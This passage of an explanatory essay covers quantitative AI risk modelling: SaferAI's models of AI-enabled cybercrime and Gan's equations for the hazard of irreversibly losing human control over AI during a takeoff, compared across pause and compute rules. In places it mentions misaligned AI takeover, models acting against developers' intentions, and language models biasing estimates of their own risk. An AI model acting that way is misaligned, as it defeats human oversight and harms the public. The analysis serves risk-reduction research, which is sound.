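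The probability that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the probabilities that its steps succeed. Murray and colleagues divide an attack into as many as 14 kinds of step, using a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assume that the attack fails if any step fails. The next table shows a made-up five-step attack in which AI raises each step's chance of success from 50% to 70%.

| Steps raised from 0.5 to 0.7 | Overall chance of success | Compared with no AI |
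|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 1 |
| 1 | 4.4% | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 6.1% | 2.0 times |
| 3 | 8.6% | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 12.0% | 3.8 times |
| 5 | 16.8% | 5.4 times |

The five improvements are the same size, but the first adds 1.3 percentage points to the overall chance of success and the fifth adds 4.8. An evaluation that tests AI on one step at a time could show five modest gains without revealing the fivefold rise in successful attacks. If the other three factors each rise 1.5-fold at the same time, total harm rises 18-fold.

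### From benchmark scores to estimates

Murray and colleagues measure AI capability with two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies paid researchers to report. They rank the tasks in each by difficulty and summarise an AI system's capability as the hardest task it can do. Each uncertain factor then depends on the system's capability on one of the benchmarks. For example, an expert might estimate the chance that a criminal group completes a certain step if its AI can solve every task up to a given difficulty.

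The benchmarks are only loosely related to the factors they are used to estimate. In the models, the ransom payment depends on Cybench because some Cybench tasks involve encryption, but Murray and colleagues doubt that ransom size has much to do with either Cybench or BountyBench. Ranking the tasks by difficulty also misrepresents what a system can do. The best system on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. In the models, it counts as able to do the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

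Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for the ransomware model. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The model has ten uncertain factors, each estimated at five levels of capability, so every expert made 50 estimates per round. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, this one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

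For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert then looked for implausible values. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for such simulated panels, which are cheap enough to produce thousands of estimates and fast enough to keep up with new threats. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that using language models to estimate the risk from language models is circular, especially once those models become capable enough to bias the answers.

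### Combining the estimates

To combine the estimates, Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each expert's range for each factor. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution of expected harm. For the ransomware model, with simulated experts and the AI of late 2025, 90% of the results lie between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year.

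Drawing every value from the same expert preserves any tendency for high estimates to occur together, which averaging each factor separately would lose. Suppose one expert believes AI leaves all four factors unchanged, and another believes it doubles all four. The average estimate for each factor is a 1.5-fold rise, and multiplying these averages gives 5.1. But the first expert's factors multiply to 1 and the second's to 16, so the average product is 8.5. Expected harm is higher when high values occur together, even if each factor's average is the same.

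### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional rise was in fraud by amateurs, where the simulated experts thought AI would help personalise emails and research victims. Expected harm was higher still at the stronger level, where AI can do every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so the share of seven in nine is not representative of cybercrime as a whole.

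Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall seems to come from the method. The estimates without AI often had a long tail of high values, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges. This lowered the average even where they expected little change.

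Human and simulated experts can be compared only on the ransomware model. On that model, the humans expected much larger increases in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. Their probability estimates differed by at most 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

Multiplying the estimates turns such differences into a large gap. If one group's estimates are half the other's for the number of actors, attempts and damage, and 6% lower for each of five steps, its total is about one-eleventh of the other's. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the results for the eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore be too low.

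The late-2025 results are also out of date. They assume the AI of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, up from 12.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024. Since October 2025, METR's time horizon, which draws partly on cybersecurity tasks, has more than tripled. It measures general progress rather than successful attacks, but the increase suggests that the stronger setting may now be the better guide.

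Newer scores on the same benchmarks would not fully solve the problem. A commenter on SaferAI's summary doubts that benchmark scores reveal much about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic. SaferAI agrees that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of its risk models, and plans to add evidence from more realistic simulated networks and incident records.

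### Dividing the increase among the factors

Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to find which factor contributes most to the increase in harm. The calculation starts with every factor at its level without AI, then switches the factors to their levels with AI one at a time and records how much harm changes at each switch. A factor's Shapley value is the average change in harm from switching it, taken over all possible orders of switching.

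The dollar increase in harm attributed to each factor depends on the order in which the factors are changed. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success, raises damage 1.5-fold and the number of actors 1.2-fold, and leaves attempts unchanged, so that harm rises 3.6-fold from $100 million. Doubling the chance of success adds $100 million if it is done first, but $180 million if it is done last. On a logarithmic scale, it adds ln 2, or 0.69, in any order. Murray and colleagues therefore use logarithms, which in this example attribute 54% of the increase to the chance of success, 32% to damage and 14% to the number of actors.

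Logarithms make it simple to divide the increase among the factors because they remove the interaction between them. So the shares don't show how much of the dollar increase depends on several factors rising together. They also don't show the size of the increase, since the shares can be the same whether harm barely changes or rises tenfold.

No factor dominated across the nine models. A factor that was crucial in one scenario could be unimportant or even fall in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of detection and attackers' limited infrastructure.

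For the ransomware model, SaferAI's summary also uses the human estimates to show how much each step contributed to the rise in the chance of success. Most of the rise came from a single step with the AI of late 2025, while the contributions were more even with the stronger AI. If that is right, multiplication across steps was still a minor effect in 2025 and grows as AI gets better at more steps.

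### Steps that rise together

Step probabilities can be multiplied even when the steps are not independent, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Murray and colleagues ask for estimates of this kind. The condition matters because companies with poor security tend to be weak in several places, so an attacker who has completed one step is more likely than average to complete the next. An expert who forgets the condition and gives the average chance across all companies will make the overall estimate too low.

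Uncertainty about the AI is harder to handle. The models base their estimates for the steps on the same one or two benchmark scores, so the estimates rise together when the scores rise. But an AI system may be better or worse at real attacks than its scores indicate, probably at many steps at once.

Suppose that, at a given score, each of five steps is equally likely to have a 50% or a 90% chance of success, for an average of 70%. If the steps vary independently, the chance that all five succeed is 16.8%, as in the table above. If one hidden factor makes all five chances 50% or all five 90%, the overall chance is either 3.1% or 59%, which averages 31%. The expected number of successful attacks is then nearly twice as high, even though the average for each step is still 70%.

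SaferAI's models leave out most of this effect. They draw from one expert at a time, which captures differences between experts, but they still treat each expert's uncertainties about the separate factors as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption "rarely justified" in AI risk models, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. They explain that modellers make the assumption anyway because the number of pairs of factors that might be linked grows quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten.

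Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, recommends two methods from finance and engineering. A copula joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution without changing any of them, so a modeller could keep the experts' ranges and add a tendency for high values to occur together. A Markov chain describes a process as moves between states, which would allow for partial success at a step, whereas Murray and colleagues count each step only as a success or a failure. SaferAI has considered copulas but is unsure they would help, because experts would have to estimate the extra parameters and might do so badly.

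### Ceilings, zeros and shared errors

Rising capability can multiply the chance of success only so far, because no probability can exceed 1. The chance of success in the ransomware model starts at 6.4%, so even a perfect AI could raise it only about 16-fold. If AI perfected every step but one, and that one stayed at 50%, half of all attempts would still fail, which would halve that limit. Steps that already succeed 85% of the time have so little room to improve that Murray and colleagues didn't ask for new estimates of them.

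Unlike probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage per attack have no fixed limit. Experts disagreed about them far more than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew at higher levels of capability. The evidence is therefore weakest for the quantities that could grow most.

If an attack is so difficult that nobody attempts it today, a multiplier can't estimate its future harm. Today's harm is zero, so any multiple of it is also zero, even if AI makes the attack easy. Murray and colleagues concede that their approach does not cover entirely new kinds of attack, and that estimating how many people would try something new is a different problem from estimating growth in an existing crime.

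Small biases multiply just as real gains do. If ten factors are each 20% too high, their product is 6.2 times too high. Unrelated errors of 20% would partly cancel and typically leave the product wrong by a factor of only about 1.8. A bias that affects the estimates with and without AI equally also cancels when one estimate is divided by the other. The greatest danger is a shared bias about what AI adds, which seems especially likely when a single language model simulates all the experts.

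Records of real incidents could expose such a bias, but SaferAI had not yet tested the models against any when it published its summary. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage, which would need review if yearly estimates of real harm showed no effect. A smaller predicted effect would be much harder to check. In the surveys SaferAI used for the ransomware model, the average payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in a later one, so a 1.5-fold effect of AI could easily go unnoticed.

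### Attackers and defenders who respond

In the first section's terms, these models are one-way chains that begin with capability. They include neither compute nor dates, so estimating expected harm in 2028 requires a separate capability forecast. If steady progress multiplies each of the four factors by 1.5 every year, expected harm is 5.1 times its starting level after one year, 26 times after two and 130 times after three.

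This growth is very fast, but it does not accelerate without feedback. If a compute shortage halved capability growth, and the factors responded in proportion, each factor would grow about 1.22-fold a year and harm would grow 2.25-fold. Because the factors multiply, harm is highly sensitive to how fast capability grows.

The commenter on SaferAI's summary objects that more criminals would attack if attacks became very profitable, and that companies would spend more on security if their losses grew. SaferAI's models leave out both responses. Murray and colleagues justify holding defences constant partly by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

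Two made-up examples show how much such responses could change the result. In the first, attempts rise by 0.5% for each 1% rise in an attacker's expected gain per attempt. If the chance of success and the gain from a success both rise 1.5-fold, the expected gain rises 2.25-fold, and attempts rise by a further factor of 1.5. Total harm then rises 7.6-fold instead of 5.1-fold.

In the second example, defenders respond to losses by cutting the chance of a successful attack by 0.5% for each 1% rise in total harm. This creates a closed loop with a strength of −0.5, so the multiplier from the section on feedback, 1 / (1 − loop strength), is two-thirds. Multiplying the logarithm of the 5.1-fold rise by two-thirds gives a 2.9-fold rise instead. Defences take time to improve, so harm could approach the full 5.1-fold rise before they do.

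Adding such a loop would require a different kind of model. SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which probabilities depend on which others. Jackson and colleagues explain that the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop. Modellers can get around this by copying each variable for each period, so that this year's losses affect next year's defences, but they then need many more estimates. Jackson and colleagues also suggest simulating individual attackers and defenders, or replacing the static models often.

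Another assumption in the models is that attackers can use AI without restriction. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past an AI developer's safeguards. That factor should apply only to the harm AI adds, since criminals without AI would carry on as before. If one attacker in five gained access, and AI made those attackers 5.1 times as harmful, total harm would rise 1.8-fold. Multiplying the whole formula by one-fifth would incorrectly give almost no increase in harm.

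The commenter would prefer to show experts a new AI system and ask them directly how much damage it will cause, because their answers could take all these responses into account. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* took a similar approach in biology, asking 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several hypothetical capabilities. This fivefold rise is about the same as in the four-factor example, but a single overall estimate does not show which steps the experts thought AI would make easier, or whether they had allowed for better defences.

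SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that broad ones lead them to imagine different scenarios without realising it. The commenter answers that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and SaferAI's formula merely hides this. SaferAI concedes that the advantage of narrow questions may be lost when the answers are multiplied. It would like to collect estimates of both the individual steps and the total, and use the estimates of the total to find where its formula is unrealistic.

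## How do compute growth and capability growth combine in models of losing control of AI?

Two working papers by the economist Li Gan, both dated November 2026, put compute, capability and scenario progress into one set of equations, whereas SaferAI's models of cybercrime include neither compute nor dates. Both papers model an irreversible loss of human control over AI and measure scenario progress by the accumulated hazard of that loss. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyzes what a regulator can promise about a single AI laboratory. *Agreements Have a Clock*, the paper on international pauses from the first section, adds a rival country. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code for both papers.

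### From hazard to probability

Adding up the monthly hazard from the first section gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

The formula comes from multiplying chances of survival. Over a very short interval, the chance of survival is 1 minus the product of the hazard and the interval's length. The product of these chances over the whole period approaches e^(−*H*) as the intervals get shorter, where *H* is the cumulative hazard. The probability never exceeds 1, even when *H* does. For example, with a hazard of 0.1 a month for a year, *H* is 1.2 and the probability is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%.

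When the hazard *H* is small, it nearly equals the probability, so halving the hazard nearly halves the risk. When *H* is large, the probability changes proportionally less than *H* does. For example, a probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. Halving that *H* lowers the probability to 50%, and doubling it raises the probability only to 94%. Changes that multiply the hazard can therefore seem to weaken each other when a modeller reports their effects as probabilities.

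### The equations

Both papers use the capability index from the first section, here written *F*, and call its rise from 0 (the Automated Coder) to 1 the takeoff period. Total compute *K* doubles every six months. Capability advances at the pace

d*F*/d*t* = θ × 10^*F* × (*xK*)^0.5,

where *x* is the share of compute that goes to capability research and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent of 0.5 is the elasticity from the first section, and the factor 10^*F*, which grows from 1 to 10, represents AI's help with research.

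The hazard per month is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*).

The first term in the brackets is state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. The longer such a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. The second term is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Step hazard is proportional to the pace of advance. Safety knowledge *S* reduces both hazards in the same proportion. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to *S* halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one.

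How much safety knowledge grows each month depends on the share of compute used for safety research. At the usual share of 5%, a month of research reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. Returns diminish steeply, so moving all of a laboratory's compute into safety research makes safety knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast.

In Gan's model, the pace of capability research depends on the amount of compute, while the pace of safety research depends only on its share of compute. If the shares stay constant, compute growth therefore speeds up only capability research. Gan also tests a version in which safety research benefits from compute growth, and there every rule he compares reduces risk by more.

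### Eighteen months at full speed

In the main scenario, the laboratory gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The next table applies the equations to this case.

| Month | Compute | Pace of advance | Capability index | Hazard per month | Probability of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0% |
| 6 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 4% |
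| 12 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.29 | 0.035 | 15% |
| 15 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 29% |
| 17 | 7.1 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 18 | 8 | 28 | 1 | 1.20 | 75% |

Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, when capability rises through the second half of its index. Nearly half of the total falls in the last month.

The pace rises 28-fold because eightfold growth in compute multiplies it by the square root of 8, or 2.8, and AI's help with research multiplies it by 10. The monthly hazard rises more, about 255-fold, because each unit of capability also becomes 9 times as dangerous, after allowing for safety knowledge gained along the way. On a logarithmic scale, compute growth directly accounts for less than a fifth of the rise in hazard. It also makes every level of capability arrive sooner, an indirect effect that the next section measures by switching off links in the model.

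These factors describe the full-speed path, and they overstate how strongly hazard responds to speed. Gan chose *h* and *k* so that state and step hazard are equal throughout that path. If a laboratory halved its pace at a given level of capability, the step hazard would halve but the state hazard would stay the same, so the total monthly hazard would fall by a quarter.

### Judgments behind the numbers

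All of these figures are assumed rather than estimated from data. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, gives the 18 months and the 75% "for the sake of example". The group stresses that it is uncertain how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to align AI with human intentions. Gan added further assumptions: the doubling time of compute, the exponent of 0.5, the tenfold gain from AI's help, the equal split between state and step hazard, and the concentration of danger in the second half of the index.

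The estimate of how productive safety research is has particularly weak support. The AI Futures Project supposed that third-party risk assessors and a government cap on risk could reduce the probability from 75% to about 40%. Gan represents that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with compute growth also stopped, and solves for the productivity that gives 40%, which is 8.3% a month. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces this kind of hazard, and most of the results below depend on it.

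Other forecasts are much less pessimistic. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The length of the takeoff period is just as uncertain, with the AI Futures Model's median forecasts ranging from 9 to 18 months and its 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Repeating the analysis with a 36-month takeoff leaves the direction of nearly all the comparisons unchanged but moves some of the best dates for a pause by more than a year.

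### Why slowing down can lower or raise risk

A slower laboratory takes the same steps in capability but spends longer at each level. Suppose a laboratory crosses some range of capability in one month, with 0.05 of state hazard and 0.05 of step hazard, for a total of 0.10. At half the pace, the crossing takes two months, so state hazard doubles to 0.10 while step hazard stays at 0.05. The total rises by half to 0.15, even though the average hazard per month falls from 0.10 to 0.075.

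The extra month lowers risk overall only if safety research makes good use of it. Gan calculates the value of a short pause, with compute growth also stopped, as

reduction in *H* per month of pause = *m* × *A* − *w*.

Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained per month, *A* is the hazard still to come and *w* is the state hazard of the model the laboratory keeps in use. At the start of the takeoff period, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so a month of delay reduces the hazard by about 0.117 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. The benefit of delay shrinks as the takeoff proceeds and turns negative at month 15.9, because by then the model in use is very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

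By contrast, the AI Futures Project most wants to slow down late in the takeoff, when rushing is more dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. The disagreement depends on how much safety research benefits from stronger models and how well lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones.

Gan tests both for a 12-month pause in which research compute goes to safety. When the productivity of safety research triples over the takeoff, an immediate pause is still best. When half of all knowledge becomes obsolete as capability rises, the best time to start the pause is month 2.1, but waiting until then brings almost no benefit. With both changes, the best start is month 9.2, which leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Pausing late also becomes more valuable if the danger continues after the takeoff period, because the knowledge gained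 protects people for longer.

### When compute keeps growing during a pause

A real pause in research would probably not stop chip deliveries. In the main scenario, compute quadruples during a 12-month pause, so research resumes at twice the pace it would otherwise have at that level of capability. If the pause comes at the very start, this advantage shrinks to about 35% by the final milestone, and the laboratory completes the takeoff in about 11 months of research instead of 18. The pause therefore delays the final milestone by only 5.2 months.

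This faster passage can reduce risk even if the pause produces no progress in safety research. To isolate the effect, Gan sets the productivity of safety research to zero. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard because the initial model stays in use longer. If compute did not grow, this would be the only effect, and the risk would rise slightly. With growing compute, the laboratory also spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models, which subtracts 0.201 from the hazard. Overall, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. The benefit disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8, and a pause starting at month 15 raises the probability by 7.7 points.

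The equations make step hazard exactly proportional to the pace of capability growth. Crossing a range of capability twice as fast doubles the monthly step hazard for half as long, so the total stays the same. The equations therefore give little support to the common worry that unused compute will build up into an "overhang" during a pause and cause a dangerous sprint once it ends. If danger grew more than proportionally with speed, for instance because people could no longer check one model before the next arrived, the sprint could add more risk than the pause had avoided.

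The laboratory could also use its extra compute to avoid sprinting. After pausing for a year, it can follow its original research path exactly 12 months late, using 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. Under the strictest policy that Gan tests, the laboratory uses all its compute for safety research for a year, then follows the original path and uses the remaining compute for safety. This reduces the probability of catastrophe to 2% at the assumed productivity of safety research, and to 8% if that productivity is about 30% lower.

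### A rival that gains from waiting

A growing stock of compute makes a pause between two countries harder to sustain. In Gan's example, a follower starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and ideas that spread from the leader. This diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress but fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops.

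If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes after one year, it catches up in 8.6 months. If it resumes after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but compute grows 16-fold in two years, which makes the follower's own research four times as fast. Diffusion does not speed up with compute, so the catch-up time falls only by about half. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, the catch-up time would fall from 6.0 to 1.7 months.

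With less time to respond, inspectors have to discover secret programmes faster. If they have a constant chance *m* per month of discovering one, the chance of discovery within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), the same formula as for catastrophe. In the example, a 32% chance of discovery before the follower catches up is enough to deter cheating, which requires an *m* of 0.032 at the start and 0.067 after two years. The two countries are willing to pay for an *m* of at most 0.056, and the required *m* reaches that limit in month 18.9.

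The date depends on payoffs that Gan made up for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. When he replaces the illustrative risks with the scenario's own, the agreement is viable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to resume racing is not credible. The shrinking response time is more robust than these dates because it requires only growing compute and a fixed gap.

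### Which rules reduce risk, and what they cost

Gan compares six rules for a laboratory, most of them based on the AI Futures Project's proposals:

- *Compute floors* reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which leaves little for capability research.
- A *safety pause* stops capability research for a year and gives its compute to safety research.
- A *customer pause* stops both kinds of research and gives all compute to customers.
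- A *hazard ceiling* slows capability research whenever the monthly hazard would exceed a limit, and moves the freed compute to safety research.
- A *model lag* allows only older AI models to help with capability research.
- A *safety floor* moves compute from customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone.

The table gives the probability of catastrophe under each rule. In the first two columns of results, every rule except the safety floor delays milestones by up to 12 months. The second column assumes that safety research is a quarter as productive, and adjusts the hazard so that the risk at full speed stays at 75%. The last column comes from Gan's model of two countries and gives the combined risk when a rival races at full speed. Its compute floors are slightly stricter.

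| Rule | Main scenario | Weak safety research | Main scenario with a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full speed) | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Compute floors | 16% | 60% | 41% |
| Safety pause | 20% | 54% | 29% |
| Customer pause | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| Hazard ceiling | 65% | over 99% | 97% |
| Model lag | 68% | 87% | 87% |
| Safety floor | 46% | 68% | 57% |

The rules that move compute into safety research early do best. A safety pause leaves a risk of 20%, while a customer pause of the same length leaves a risk of 63%, so how the freed compute is used matters far more than the delay itself.

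The hazard ceiling does surprisingly badly for a rule that limits danger directly. It takes effect only after about 13 months, when the models in use are already dangerous, and then keeps the laboratory close to the limit for many months. With a racing rival, the late slowdown also lets the follower catch up at a high level of capability. The AI Futures Project considers a risk limit the best of its options if assessors apply it well, partly because it would reward safer designs and closer monitoring. Gan's ceiling can only slow research and move compute, so it leaves out much of the argument for a risk limit.

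Building safety knowledge takes time that extra compute can't eliminate. Without it, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Even if all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling takes about 17 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule could meet this ceiling without delaying the takeoff by more than a year.

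The last column assumes that the danger ends for everyone when the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because that country can then protect the rest. The benefit of one country's restraint depends heavily on this assumption. If the follower also has to complete its own takeoff, the probability is 99% at full speed and still 94% after the leader's safety pause.

Customers bear much of the burden of safety. Under the strictest policy, they receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. Under a less strict version, with 7.5 months of safety research at the start, they lose 4.1% over five years and about half over the first two. This version leaves a risk of 8%, compared with 2% for the strictest.

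A laboratory could also do more safety research without delaying capability growth. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that diverts compute from customers, mostly early in the takeoff. When customers lose 11.5% of their services over the takeoff period, the modeled probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a version with lower initial risk. Also allowing cuts to capability research, at the same 11.5% budget, lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

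### Incidents as a brake

In both of the main papers, compute grows on a fixed schedule that neither revenue nor danger affects, and the only event in the scenario is the catastrophe itself. Real developers also respond to smaller events. Incidents in 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training. Progress through a risk scenario can therefore create a negative feedback loop, in which greater danger slows the growth of the capability that causes it.

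The equations give a rough idea of how much such a brake would slow progress. Stopping a third of a laboratory's research compute slows its progress by only 18%, because the exponent on compute is 0.5. A complete two-week stop delays the final milestone by about five days if it happens at the beginning of the takeoff, and by about 12 days if it happens at month 15. The delays are shorter than two weeks because chips keep arriving during the stop. If chip deliveries stopped too, the delay would be the full two weeks in both cases.

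Isolated pauses would also have to offset a rapidly rising pace of research. At month 15 of the full-speed path, research is more than seven times as fast as at the start, so stops would have to take up about 86% of the time to bring the average pace back to its initial level. Incidents could restrain a takeoff like this one only if they became much more frequent, or each caused a longer stop, as capability grew.

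A lasting change in how a laboratory uses its compute has a larger effect. Halving the share that goes to capability research throughout the takeoff delays the end of the takeoff by about four months. But the laboratory could undo this delay by buying twice as many chips. Gan acknowledges that a laboratory under such a limit might invest to restore its speed, but his model excludes this response.

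The hazard ceiling already contains a feedback loop of this kind, because it cuts research compute in response to danger. Its poor results suggest that if serious incidents become common only once models are very capable, developers may slow down just when staying with the current model is most dangerous. An incident that exposes a problem early could be much more useful, especially if the developer moves the idle compute into safety research. It might also teach researchers something they could not have learned from tests, an effect the equations leave out.

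Competition can weaken the brake further. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that each gain from finishing first but bear only part of the danger they create. In its illustration, three racing laboratories complete the takeoff in 18 months, but under a common rule on research shares it would take 69 months. An incident that alarms only one laboratory does not change the others' reasons to race. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 does not solve this problem in the model, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

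But rivals may not completely offset a pause. The AI Futures Project argues that slower American development would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. For this reason, a follower six months behind in Gan's example takes a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The effect would be smaller between companies that make most of their own discoveries. Gan finds that if all laboratories published their findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead.

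An incident could slow training without soon slowing the growth of compute. Anthropic orders its capacity at least a year ahead, so an incident today would have little effect on the chips it receives over the next year. A fixed compute schedule may therefore be a reasonable approximation for an 18-month takeoff, even if alarmed investors or governments would eventually cut spending. In a slower takeoff, they would have time to do so, and a model that leaves out these cuts could overstate the compute available in the most dangerous months.

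## How can a modeller test a simulation for coupling?

Switching links off and running the simulation again is a more reliable test for coupling than inspecting its output or equations. A steep curve in the output is not evidence of coupling, because growing factors can multiply with no feedback between them. Reading the equations may not be enough either, because in a large simulation a link can exist in the code and hardly affect the result, or two weak links can matter only in combination.

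A full test has six steps:

1. Choose the output, its scale, and the date or event at which to read it.
2. Run the simulation with every combination of links on and off.
3. Calculate the interaction from these runs.
4. Cut each feedback loop by fixing one of its variables on the path it follows without feedback.
5. Raise one variable in each loop by 1% and measure how much of the change comes back around the loop.
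6. Repeat the runs with different delays and shorter time steps.

### Four runs of one equation

Gan's capability equation from the previous section is small enough to test by hand. With his published parameters and half of all compute in capability research, it becomes

d*F*/d*t* = 0.0123 × 10^*F* × 2^(*t*/12),

where *F* is the capability index and *t* is the number of months since the Automated Coder. The first number is the starting pace, and 10^*F* is AI's help with research. The last factor is the effect of compute growth, which by itself doubles research speed every 12 months.

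Replacing 10^*F* with 1 switches off the feedback, and replacing 2^(*t*/12) with 1 stops compute growth. Gan does not report these runs, but the equation has an exact solution in all four cases (neither, either or both terms replaced).

| Links switched on | Months to the endpoint (*F* = 1) | Capability at month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81 | 0.22 |
| Compute growth only | 30 | 0.39 |
| Feedback only | 32 | 0.31 |
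| Both | 18 | 1.00 |

Feedback shortens the takeoff by reducing the research needed to reach the endpoint from 81 months to about 32, measured at the initial level of compute. Compute growth shortens it further by letting a laboratory do those 32 months of research in 18 months.

### Why the choice of output matters

Atmospheric scientists call the next step factor separation. Stein and Alpert introduced it in *Factor separation in numerical simulations* (1993), and Lunt, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations*, compare it with its alternatives. For two links, the formula is

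interaction = both − first only − second only + neither.

The effect on the endpoint date is easiest to measure in months saved relative to the run with neither link. Compute growth alone saves 51 months and feedback alone saves 49, which add up to more than the 81 months that run takes. Together they save 63 months, so the joint effect is 37 months less than additive. It is also less than multiplicative. Compute growth alone makes the takeoff 2.7 times as fast and feedback alone makes it 2.6 times as fast. Multiplying these would give 6.9, but the two together make it only 4.5 times as fast.

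The result is the opposite for capability at month 18. Compute growth alone adds 0.17 to the index, feedback alone adds 0.09, and the two together add 0.78. The separate gains sum to only 0.26, so interaction accounts for two-thirds of the joint gain. Multiplying the separate effects predicts an index 2.5 times as high as with neither link, but the actual index is 4.5 times as high.

Both results come from the same four curves. The endpoint is a fixed distance away, so once one link has shortened the time to reach it by 50 months, the other can shorten it only a little more. Capability at a fixed date has no such limit before the endpoint, and extra compute gets the laboratory sooner to a level at which AI helps more.

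The result also depends on when the modeller measures it. Interaction makes up 13% of the joint gain in capability at month 6, 32% at month 12 and 67% at month 18. A modeller who stopped the simulation at month 6 would conclude that the links are nearly independent.

The scale used to measure capability also matters. Each link raises capability when it acts alone, and both together raise it further, so some relabelling of the capability axis would make the effects add up exactly. No relabelling could do this in the first section's min(*A*, *T*) example.

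Switching a link off completely is also an extreme test, because a policy is more likely to slow compute growth than to stop it. In this model, feedback makes the endpoint's date less sensitive to compute growth. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, the endpoint would arrive 4.5 months later with feedback and nearly 12 months later without it.

### From capability to risk

To carry the test to risk, a modeller can use the hazard per unit of capability gained, which on Gan's full-speed path is 0.381 × 9^*F*. Adding this up from zero to the level reached gives

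cumulative hazard = 0.173 × (9^*F* − 1),

and the usual formula converts the result to a probability. At month 18, the four runs give about 10%, 21%, 16% and 75%. About three-quarters of the joint rise of 65 percentage points is interaction.

This shortcut leaves out changes in exposure time and safety learning, because Gan's density holds only on the full-speed path. His full hazard equation includes both. The next table compares the results, with the hazard functions and the share of compute for safety research unchanged.

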